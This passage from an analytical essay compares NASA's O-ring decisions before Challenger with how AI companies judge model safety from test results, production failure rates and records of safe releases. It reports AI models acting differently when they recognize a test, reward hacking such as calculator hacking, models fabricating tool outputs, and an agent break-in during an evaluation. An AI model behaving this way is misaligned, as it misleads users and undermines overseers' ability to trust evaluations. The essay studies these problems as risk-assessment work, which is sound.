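Rare failures are hard to find after release too. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior, and calculated that they could expect to catch any kind that occurred at a rate of at least 1 in 35,000 conversations. A behavior at that minimum rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is thin, because the audit found only one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, in a retrospective trial.

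They also admit that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it once is about 10%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each held one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week, and the company might still never see it.

### Models that can recognize a test

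Ground tests missed the O-ring problem as well. Thiokol fired seven motors before the first shuttle launch, and the Commission's table lists no O-ring anomaly for any of them. The second flight then produced the deepest O-ring erosion ever found in a joint between motor segments.

Still, a booster burns the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model can pick up on signs that it is in a test, and this evaluation awareness may change what it does. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

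| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the exchange as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning concerns how someone will check or score its work | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| The model's written reasoning states that this is a test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The alignment tests included a set on scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended goals) that Apollo Research and OpenAI had published in September 2025.

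The first row is less alarming than it looks, because it shows how well the model can tell tests from real conversations when someone asks it to. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests seem to have involved people trying out its abilities or doing homework. The third row is closer to what we want to know, and the gap there is still very large.

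A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its answer. But in the alignment tests, a monitoring model more often flagged this awareness as having affected the tested model's decisions. All of this relies on reading the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason in ways that are harder to read or learn to hide their intent.

If a model misbehaves only when its input shows no sign of a test, adding more test questions of the same kind won't expose the failure, and ten versions could all pass. The developer would have to find the failure in the logs or in a test that looks like real use. Deployment simulation does fairly well as such a test, since all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

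Agents are harder to test realistically because they run commands and change files. Williams and colleagues note that a test that lets an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm it was meant to predict. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation, showed that this danger is real.

One way around this is to have another model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on sessions drawn from about 120,000 in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. A judging model saw a real session and a simulated one side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The second figure is close to the 50% expected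 from guessing, although a better judge might still spot differences.

A sample of ChatGPT conversations would also miss an incident like the one at Hugging Face, so the company needs separate records of what its agents do. Prompt review of those records matters more than prompt inspection of the boosters did, because an agent can repeat a harmful action many times before anyone looks. More than a month passed before Thiokol opened the badly eroded nozzle joint from the April 1985 flight, but flights were weeks apart and the joint sat unused in the meantime.

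### Errors that scatter

Perhaps models fail in such a random way that there is no pattern to get used to. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide the best evidence for this. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It runs from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for pure scatter.

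They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even when they compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and possibly less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

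Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make the comparison with Challenger more relevant in one way, because Challenger was an industrial accident. But scattered errors might seem unable to form the kind of series that people learn to accept.

That doesn't follow, because an error can be unpredictable each time and still recur at a very predictable rate. Suppose a model's code passes a certain check in 99 of 100 attempts at a programming task, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The average is 0.99, so bias² is 0.01², or 0.0001. The variance is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. Variance makes up 99% of the error, so the model counts as almost perfectly incoherent on this check. Yet its failure rate is a steady 1%, and could be 1% again in the next version. By this measure, any rare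 failure of a single check is nearly all variance. The published results combine many checks and questions, so they aren't all this extreme, but the same reasoning applies.

In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) argues that the paper measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they agree with reality. She says it misses a third kind of failure, which she calls epistemic drift, where a model stays consistent and keeps passing its checks while its answers gradually become less accurate over successive updates.

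The first half of this is not quite fair, because bias is the distance from the correct answer, so a model that was consistently wrong on the test questions would score badly. Kinne's point that the method needs questions with known answers is stronger. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this requirement, and much real use involves questions without known answers. Measuring a fixed model once also can't show a trend across updates, though a company could repeat the measurement on each version.

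Kinne has no example of a language model drifting this way. Her main evidence is a 2025 study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization. Devices that had skipped clinical trials were overrepresented among those recalled. This suggests the regulator approved some devices on weak evidence, but a device that fails within a year may have been bad from the start. Kinne also founded a company that offers a method for detecting epistemic drift, so she has a stake in the answer.

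### Failures that came back

OpenAI's production data offer a direct check on whether failures recur across versions, because Williams and colleagues measured them all in the same way. These are the rates per 100,000 answers for seven of the nine kinds of prohibited content in their four-version comparison:

| Prohibited content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
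| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe help involving self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The other two, extremism and sexual content involving minors, increased overall. Between August 2025 and March 2026, six of the nine went up and three went down, and none disappeared in any version. This record is the closest published thing to the Commission's table of O-ring damage, and it clearly shows that failures recur.

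The rates don't show much about drift, because they depend on what people ask and how well the grading model works, as well as on the model itself. For a typical category, the rate changed more from week to week within one version than it did between versions, although the largest changes came between versions. OpenAI was also updating the standing instructions and making other adjustments, which makes it harder to say what caused any particular change.

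Another result supports continuity between versions. The researchers compared their simulation with a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than this forecast. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but less accurate in most of the others. If each version failed in a completely new way, the simple forecast would have been very inaccurate.

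Reward hacking also recurred. Calculator hacking, which the researchers class as a form of it, first appeared in GPT-5.1. It persisted in GPT-5.2 at 11.0 per 100,000 answers and reached 35.2 in GPT-5.4. Lying about tools, for example by making up what a tool returned, rose from 65.0 per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.2 to 206.8 in GPT-5.4, or about one answer in 480.

The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The real rate was 21 times higher, an anomaly like the O-ring that eroded to nearly twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy blamed that erosion on a faulty ring and kept the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute their error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and report that they have since fixed the likely cause. Their explanation is a little uncomfortably similar to Mulloy's, but they had better evidence. When they ran GPT-5.4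 on its own real conversations in the simulator, most of the error remained even though the conversations now matched. They also wrote that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. Their next set of forecasts should show whether the fix worked.

The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because none of the 20 categories covers flattery itself. The closest are encouraging emotional dependence, which rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and reinforcing delusional or paranoid beliefs, which rose from 3.5 to 5.2. Both recurred, but a model can flatter people constantly without doing either.

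Outsiders have a much harder time following these series. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat simulation picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance, but outsiders still depend largely on what the company publishes to know whether a particular failure is becoming more common.

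### Which warnings can become ordinary

A warning can become a routine signal only if it is frequent and visible. Many AI failures now meet both conditions, at least inside the company. For example, a reviewer who has seen harassment rates of 70, 56 and 63 per 100,000 will probably not be shocked by a rate of 65.

Vaughan's *System Effects* cites the Commission's finding that NASA's tracking system flagged only anomalies "outside the data base". Damage that resembled earlier damage no longer stood out. An automatic alarm that goes off only when a model's failure rate differs sharply from the previous version's would have the same flaw.

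The hate figures would make a good example of a mixed signal. The rate fell by more than half from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, then returned to its earlier level in GPT-5.4. Someone who saw the drop at GPT-5.2 could reasonably have concluded that the problem was going away, though there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did.

A failure can be a weak signal even if it happens only once, so there can still be many weak signals when failures are hidden or scattered. The O-ring damage in January 1985 seemed unlikely to recur because the cold had been so unusual. A team can dismiss almost any strange answer from a language model as a one-off because it can't get the model to repeat it.

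Better records wouldn't necessarily prevent this. After Challenger, NASA set up systems to record every anomaly and follow trends over time. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam struck it during launch. Foam debris had also been a known problem for years. A few days later, the program manager held up a piece of foam of about the right size and said it probably wasn't the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. A long history of warnings gives people more chances to step in, as Vaughan points out, but it also gives them more chances to get comfortable with the problem.

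### When the first failure is the disaster

O-ring erosion varied in severity. A ring could lose some of its rubber and still seal, which is partly why 14 shuttle flights returned with damaged rings before one was lost. Many AI failures also vary in severity, so an agent may delete one unimportant file long before it deletes a company's database.

Some failures may not appear in the logs in a milder form first. Suppose a model refuses a million requests for help with a biological weapon and then answers one in full. Every refusal looked fine, and nobody approved a partial answer and then a slightly fuller one. Normalization of deviance would be the wrong name for this failure, however careless the company had been, because the theory explains how people come to accept warning signs, and there were none before the harmful answer.

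Repeated sampling, as Jones and colleagues did it, could have given a warning by showing that some of those refusals were much less secure than others. A company with such numbers is back in NASA's position and has to decide what probability of failure it will accept. If it accepts one in a million for this version, somebody will probably cite that figure when the company discusses the next one.

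## What a record of safe releases shows about the next one

Normalization of deviance depends on the everyday inference that what worked before will work again. This is often good reasoning, but the earlier trials have to be like the next one, and whatever could cause a failure has to have come up during them. For example, a chair that has held a child for years hasn't been shown to hold an adult.

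Some engineering standards apply these conditions very strictly. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions, so the good record of a slightly different version is not accepted as evidence. They think one could reasonably call this too harsh, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. The old record is still relevant, but it is hard to say how much less relevant it has become.

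### What 24 safe flights could show

Suppose that every shuttle flight had the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. By the usual convention, we can rule out any *p* that would have given this record less than a 5% chance, which leaves an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%

Just before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown safely too few times to rule out a loss on one flight in nine. The record did rule out one in six, the odds in Russian roulette, so Feynman's comparison to the game slightly overstated the odds of a loss.

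People at NASA thought the risk was much smaller than that, but their estimates varied widely. Feynman reported that working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission failure varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

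| Chance of losing a flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | almost 100% |

The safe flights did little to settle the argument, as the middle column shows. Someone who at first thought the managers' and engineers' figures equally likely would have given the managers' figure a 56% chance of being right after 24 safe flights, and about a 0.1% chance after the loss of Challenger. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

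The shuttle program lost 2 of its 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. That figure is close to the engineers' estimate, but with only two losses, the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from roughly 0.2% to 5%. The missions also differed, since NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and Columbia was lost to a different cause.

Better evidence was available before 1986. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring a solid rocket's failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and each shuttle used two solid rockets. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets carried no people, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that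 it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The dispute was about which past flights resembled the next one.

Counting only losses also ignores most of the evidence from the flights. Feynman argued that if the true risk had been 1 in 100,000, NASA would have seen a string of perfect flights, but it saw near failures. Of the 24 successful flights, 14 had O-ring damage, and none of the 24 had launched in weather nearly as cold as on the morning of Challenger's last launch.

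### A million conversations with one version

The first condition is easier to meet for a single AI model version, because the company runs the same weights each time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each answer as an independent trial, as in classical reliability engineering, and uses the failures in testing to estimate how many will occur in sustained use.

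If a company checks a million conversations and finds no serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm is about 3 in a million. This follows from the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and which puts the bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. At 500 million conversations a week, even a rate of 3 in a million would mean 1,500 seriously harmful ones.

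The bound also assumes that the company would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a company's monitoring catches only one harmful conversation in ten, a million conversations with no detected harm support a bound of 30 in a million.

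Another problem is that agents' actions may not be independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar model but excludes long contexts and agents, where one task can affect the next through memory or tools. If a thousand agents read the same corrupted file, they may all fail together, so a million actions by those agents would amount to far fewer than a million independent trials.

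### Twenty versions

For a model retrained from scratch, the relevant trial is a whole version. Suppose a company has released 20 versions, none of them turned out to be dangerous, and the next one inherits nothing from them except that the same company made it in the same way. However many conversations each version has had, the record contains 20 trials, and the upper bound on the chance that the next version is dangerous is

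1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

Another billion harmless conversations with the old versions would make people surer that those versions were safe, but wouldn't lower the 13.9% figure. Getting it under 1% would take 299 safe versions, or almost 25 years of monthly releases. Even 13.9% is optimistic, because it assumes the new version came from the same process as the old ones. If the company has also changed its data and methods, the record gives no statistical bound unless someone can argue that the changes don't matter.

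A record of safe releases is also very weak evidence that a company's evaluations work, though Barkett and colleagues think companies treat it as good evidence. If 95% of a company's versions would be harmless anyway, an evaluation that approved every version would still have a 36% chance of a perfect record over 20 releases. To learn whether an evaluation works, the company has to test it on models it knows to be dangerous, such as ones it has deliberately trained to misbehave.

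Real versions usually inherit something, from the weights themselves down to the training methods, and this should make the next one less of a gamble. A simple model shows how much. Let *h* be the chance that a version keeps its predecessor's safety-relevant behavior. Otherwise its behavior is a fresh draw, with a chance *q* of being dangerous. The chance of 20 safe versions is then

(1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)*q*)¹⁹

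and the chance that the next one is dangerous is (1 − *h*)*q*. Applying the same 5% convention gives these bounds:

| Chance that a version keeps its predecessor's behavior | Upper bound for the next version after 20 safe ones |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 13.2% |
| 90% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 0.9% |

Moderate inheritance barely helps, because the same inheritance also makes the history less informative.

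If half of the 20 versions simply inherited their behavior from their predecessors, the company has seen only about ten fresh draws. Strong inheritance does help, but mostly because of what the company knows about *h*. If only one release in a hundred is a fresh draw, the risk can't exceed 1%, whatever the record. A company relying on inheritance needs separate evidence that the relevant behavior carries over, because a run of safe releases can't provide it.

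Rising capability can loosen the bound again. Suppose odd phrasing can get a model to help with a biological weapon, but the help matters only if the model knows enough biology. If only the last three of the 20 versions knew enough, the record contains three relevant trials, and the bound is 63%. If the next version will be the first to know enough, the record contains no relevant trials and provides no bound.

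### Replacing a system with a better one

Companies usually claim that a new version is better than the last, which is a stronger claim than saying it came from the same process. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much confidence in the new system such a claim justifies. Its typical case is a nuclear plant replacing its reactor shutdown system. Regulators already use informal versions of this reasoning. In the United States, a new medical device can get simplified approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and the EU Code applies much the same logic to "similarly safe" models.

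The analysis makes these assumptions:

- Both systems do the same job in the same environment, and each has a fixed but unknown probability of failing on a random demand.
- From the old system's history, the assessor is confident to degree 1 − α that its failure probability is at most *p*.
- The assessor is confident to degree *c* that the new system is no worse than the old one.
- The new system passes *n* independent tests that represent real use, without a failure.

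An assessor can rarely justify more detailed beliefs than these, so Littlewood and colleagues consider every probability distribution that fits them and use the one that gives the worst result.

Before any tests, the chance that both beliefs are true is at least *c* − α. In that case the new system fails with probability *p* at most. In every other case, the pessimist assumes that it always fails. The expected failure probability is then at most

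1 − (*c* − α)(1 − *p*)

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system's probability of failing on a demand is then 11.1%, and almost all of that comes from the 10% doubt about the new system.

Tests bring this down fast, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. The figure is 0.5% after 10 passes and 0.104% after 1,000, but it never gets below 0.1%, the limit for the old system. The pessimist can always suppose that the new system is exactly as good as the old one, and that the old one only just met its limit. To get below 0.1%, the assessor needs grounds to think that the old system may have been much better than the limit, or even free of faults.

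Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that looks cautious but is optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start from the old system's range of likely failure rates and update it with the new system's tests. In one of their examples, after 100,000 passed tests, this gives about 9 failures per million demands, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 26 per million.

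### What an AI company would have to know

The same method works on the million harmless conversations. Treat them as making the company 95% sure that the old version causes serious harm at most 3 times in a million, and suppose it is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. These are the worst-case expected rates for the new version:

| Tests passed by the new version | Serious harm per million conversations |
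|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 |
| 100 | about 610 |
| 1,000 | about 64 |
| 10,000 | about 9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 |

For everyday failures, the old record and a moderate number of new tests together support a much stronger claim than the tests alone. But this holds only if the tests represent real use. If the new version recognizes tests and behaves better in them, passing them is weak evidence of how it behaves in real conversations, and the company may be no better off than in the top row.

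The company also has to justify the 90%. Salako and colleagues describe several possible grounds, and one of the strongest is that the new system is the old one with an added protection, so it should fail only where the old one did. A company can argue this if it puts an extra filter around the same weights. For a retrained model, it can argue only that its methods have improved, and Salako and colleagues point out that a better process can still produce an unusually bad system.

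For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value, reasoning that programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse. OpenAI's production data don't support a much higher value. Across the seven kinds of prohibited content tabulated above for GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate fell in 11 of the 21 steps from one version to the next and rose in 10. This is a crude estimate because the rates also depend on what users asked. Using 50% instead of 90% raises the figure after 1,000 tests from about 64 per million to about 330.

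The requirement that the environment stay the same may be the hardest to meet. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers reused a guidance component from Ariane 4, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. When a model becomes more capable, people give it harder tasks and more access, so the system and its environment change together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a firm building on another company's model may not control when the model changes.

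### Past models in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Anthropic's recent risk reports are close to safety cases, and they use the record of earlier models.

Anthropic (2025) wrote its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 so that the analysis could also apply to later models with similar capabilities and risks, and for that reason left out most of the evidence from after Opus 4's release. It set conditions for covering a later model, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. A similar written limit on the use of precedent could have helped the O-ring reviews.

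The outside review relied more directly on past models. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing some kinds of misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would miss. It judged this unlikely because of "experience with previous models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4". That was reasonable at the time, but as models improve, their limited capabilities become a weaker reason and the argument depends more on experience with previous models.

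Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6 bases its initial expectation of good behavior partly on experience with prior models, along with training incentives and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. Its case also rests on direct assessment of the new model. An appendix uses continuity with past models as evidence against deception that would undermine the evaluations, and as a reason to trust automated monitoring tools. If a new model broke that continuity, the expectation of good behavior and the trust in the tools could both prove wrong at the same time.

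METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is better evidence than an earlier version's because it comes from the same weights. However, it came too late to justify the release, and a few weeks of use provide little evidence about rare failures. METR also noted some mild misaligned behavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

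Incidents have also changed the estimates. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. By contrast, NASA's reviewers mostly explained each new case of O-ring damage in a way that let the flights continue.

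The record of past releases doesn't have to mislead anyone, but AI companies can mistake success for proof of safety as easily as NASA could, and retraining makes the mistake worse. NASA's 24 flights repeatedly tested one basic joint, so enough further flights would have revealed its true risk. Each retrained model partly restarts the count. The bounds on risk from 24 flights and from 20 unrelated versions are nearly the same, but an AI company with 20 safe versions can probably also point to a billion successes, which nobody at NASA could do.

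## Whether hindsight creates the pattern

The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch, too few flights to show how dangerous it was. Everyone who has studied the O-ring decisions since has known how that launch ended, and that knowledge might be enough to create the pattern. An investigator who knows that a failed O-ring destroyed the shuttle can pull every report of a burnt ring and every worried memo from the files and put them in order. Together they will seem to lead to disaster, even if the people involved had no way of seeing that at the time.

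Once people know an outcome, they judge it more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Vaughan took the problem seriously, and her account of what people at NASA believed holds up fairly well against it. The claim that those beliefs made a disaster more likely is harder to defend, because it requires a comparison with the parts that didn't fail.

### How much an ending changes the story

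The standard experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 psychology paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read a roughly 150-word passage about an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described a British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who were few but fought well in their own mountains. The campaign could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

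One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence stating how the campaign had ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of them got a false one.

English-speaking students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. Students who believed that the British had won put it at 57%. Belief in the other endings had a similar effect, raising the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38% and for each kind of stalemate by about 15 points. The four groups' average estimates for their own endings add up to 171%, although only one of those endings could have happened.

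Fischhoff used four events in six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, people who believed an outcome had happened rated it more likely than people who didn't know what had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds, though hardly anyone called the outcome inevitable. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

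The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who thought the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. This may be the more worrying result for an accident investigation, because the ending affects which facts look like signals.

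Some of the shift could be honest learning. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that mountain warfare was harder than the passage suggested. But Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who really didn't know. He asked a further 94 students to guess the answers of students who didn't know the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. Investigators who ask what NASA's managers should have seen are attempting much the same task.

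Direct repeats of these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database lists three in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people asked to ignore the ending. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025), who were also studying depressive symptoms, failed to reproduce the original result. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in many settings, so it almost certainly exists, but its size in any particular case is uncertain.

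Doubling the odds in hindsight would not be enough to create the O-ring pattern. If an engineer had put the chance of losing a flight at 1 in 100, doubling the odds would raise it to about 1 in 50, and the loss would still be far from obvious. But Fischhoff's students all read the same few sentences, while a disaster investigator chooses which of many files to quote, so hindsight could also influence the choice of evidence.

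### Working backward from a bad result

Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe how hindsight can mislead. People who know that a result was bad look for the incorrect action behind it, then for the flawed analysis that led to the action, and then for the mistaken perception that led to the analysis. At each stage they already feel sure that there is an error to find.

They think that the Presidential Commission worked this way. It was confident that NASA had been wrong to keep using the booster, and it then found rules that managers should have enforced and opinions they should have taken more seriously. But people at NASA had done many of the same things before earlier flights, and nobody involved called them mistakes afterward.

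Starbuck and Milliken's business examples show that a judgment can reverse completely. In 1979, *Business Week* praised the chairman of Braniff Airlines for his aggressive response to deregulation. A few years later the airline was bankrupt, and industry experts blamed that same response for being too aggressive. In earlier research, Starbuck and two other colleagues had concluded that the processes behind crises are substantially the same as those behind successes. If so, a list of bad habits drawn from failed organizations would also describe many healthy ones.

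The safety researcher Sidney Dekker makes a related criticism in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. He argues that investigators group fragments of behavior from different moments under a label that makes sense only in hindsight, though the fragments may have had little to do with each other at the time. He calls this cherry-picking, and he is wary of treating labels such as "complacency" as explanations. "Normalization of deviance" could easily be misused in the same way.

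Starbuck and Milliken do believe in some kind of drift. In a separate article, *Challenger* (1988), they argue that repeated successes change how likely decision-makers think success is. They say engineers and managers keep adjusting the system, with each change lowering the real chance of success, until a serious failure occurs. Their two pieces are compatible, since an organization can drift without anyone in it being able to tell. But their claim that the adjustments continue until a serious failure is open to their own criticism, because someone who starts from a serious failure and looks back will always find that they did.

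The same bias affects people who look back on good outcomes. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, when they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. An engineer who saw a shuttle come home with a lightly burnt O-ring may likewise have remembered being surer of that result than he was. Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, warns that "a surprise-free past may well portend a surprise-full future". So hindsight may have helped NASA's engineers accept the damage, as well as distorting what outsiders later wrote about them.

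### What Vaughan could correct

Vaughan argues that hindsight misled the Commission, and she has good examples. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference before the launch, the Commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed launching. This made the dispute look like one between engineers and managers, when the engineers had also disagreed among themselves.

Another example is a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a NASA engineer. According to the first volume of the Commission's report, Ray called the booster design "unacceptable". When Vaughan found the memo, she saw that the option he called unacceptable was leaving the design unchanged. He also listed changes that would make it acceptable, and later joined the team that carried them out. A reader who knows about the disaster can easily take the Commission's shorter version as a prediction of it.

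Vaughan attributes these mistakes to the way the Commission had to work. The president gave it three months. It hired government investigators, who conducted 160 interviews, briefed the commissioners and recommended witnesses. Commissioners searched the documents by name and keyword, which brought up relevant passages without the events around them. Vaughan compares these constraints to the structural secrecy and production pressure at NASA.

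She had tenure and about a decade to do the work. Her sources included the 122,000 pages of NASA documents and roughly 9,000 pages of interview transcripts, and almost 60% of the people in those interviews had never testified before the Commission. She took the decisions in chronological order. For each one, she worked out who had taken part and compared what they said later with what they had written at the time. She had first thought of sorting the interviews by topic, as she had in earlier research, but that would have separated each statement from its context.

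This is close to what Fischhoff recommended in 1974. He advised people studying a past decision to look for records made before anyone knew the outcome, such as transcripts and diaries, though he thought such records were rare. NASA was an exception because it wrote so much down.

Vaughan's method led her to drop her hypothesis of misconduct, which is the best evidence that the method worked. If she had only picked out whatever fitted the outcome, she would probably have kept that hypothesis, because it fitted very well.

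Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch decision must still contain some hindsight. She interviewed the five most important NASA managers in 1992, six years after the accident, and Fischhoff's results suggest that even honest people can't fully recover what they used to think. She also knew which part had failed when she decided which events counted as turning points. As a further safeguard, Fischhoff suggested disguising the decision, sending it to other people in the same job who don't know the outcome, and asking what they would have done. For Challenger, this would mean giving the engineering charts to engineers who didn't recognize them, and such engineers become harder to find as the case becomes more famous.

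### The parts that didn't fail

One problem remains however carefully anyone reads the documents. Vaughan studied the O-rings because they destroyed a shuttle.

Fischhoff gives a small example of the same difficulty. In 1974, the Oregon State Penitentiary gave an overnight pass to Carl Bowles, a murderer who had been a model prisoner, and he ran away. A local newspaper wrote that his record showed he could not be trusted. To find out whether the warden had misread the record, we would need the files of prisoners who got a pass and came back. If their records looked much the same, the warning signs in Bowles' record were of little use for predicting that he would run away.

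The rest of the shuttle, including the more than 700 parts that shared the boosters' failure category, is NASA's equivalent of the prisoners who came back. Vaughan takes the "acceptable risk" labels on other components as evidence that flying with known flaws was normal. But because those components had the label too, it doesn't distinguish the part that destroyed Challenger from parts that never destroyed a shuttle.

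An "acceptable risk" label doesn't show that a standard had drifted, because engineers might have accepted a hazard once and held the same limit for years. How much we can learn from the disaster depends on how many of the 700 parts had standards that loosened step by step, as the O-ring standard did.

Suppose that a loosened standard has no effect on danger, and that every serious hazard is equally likely to destroy a shuttle. Then the chance that the one responsible for a loss happens to have a loosened standard is simply the share of hazards that have one:

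| Share of serious hazards with a loosened standard | Chance that one loss involves such a hazard | Chance that two losses both do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

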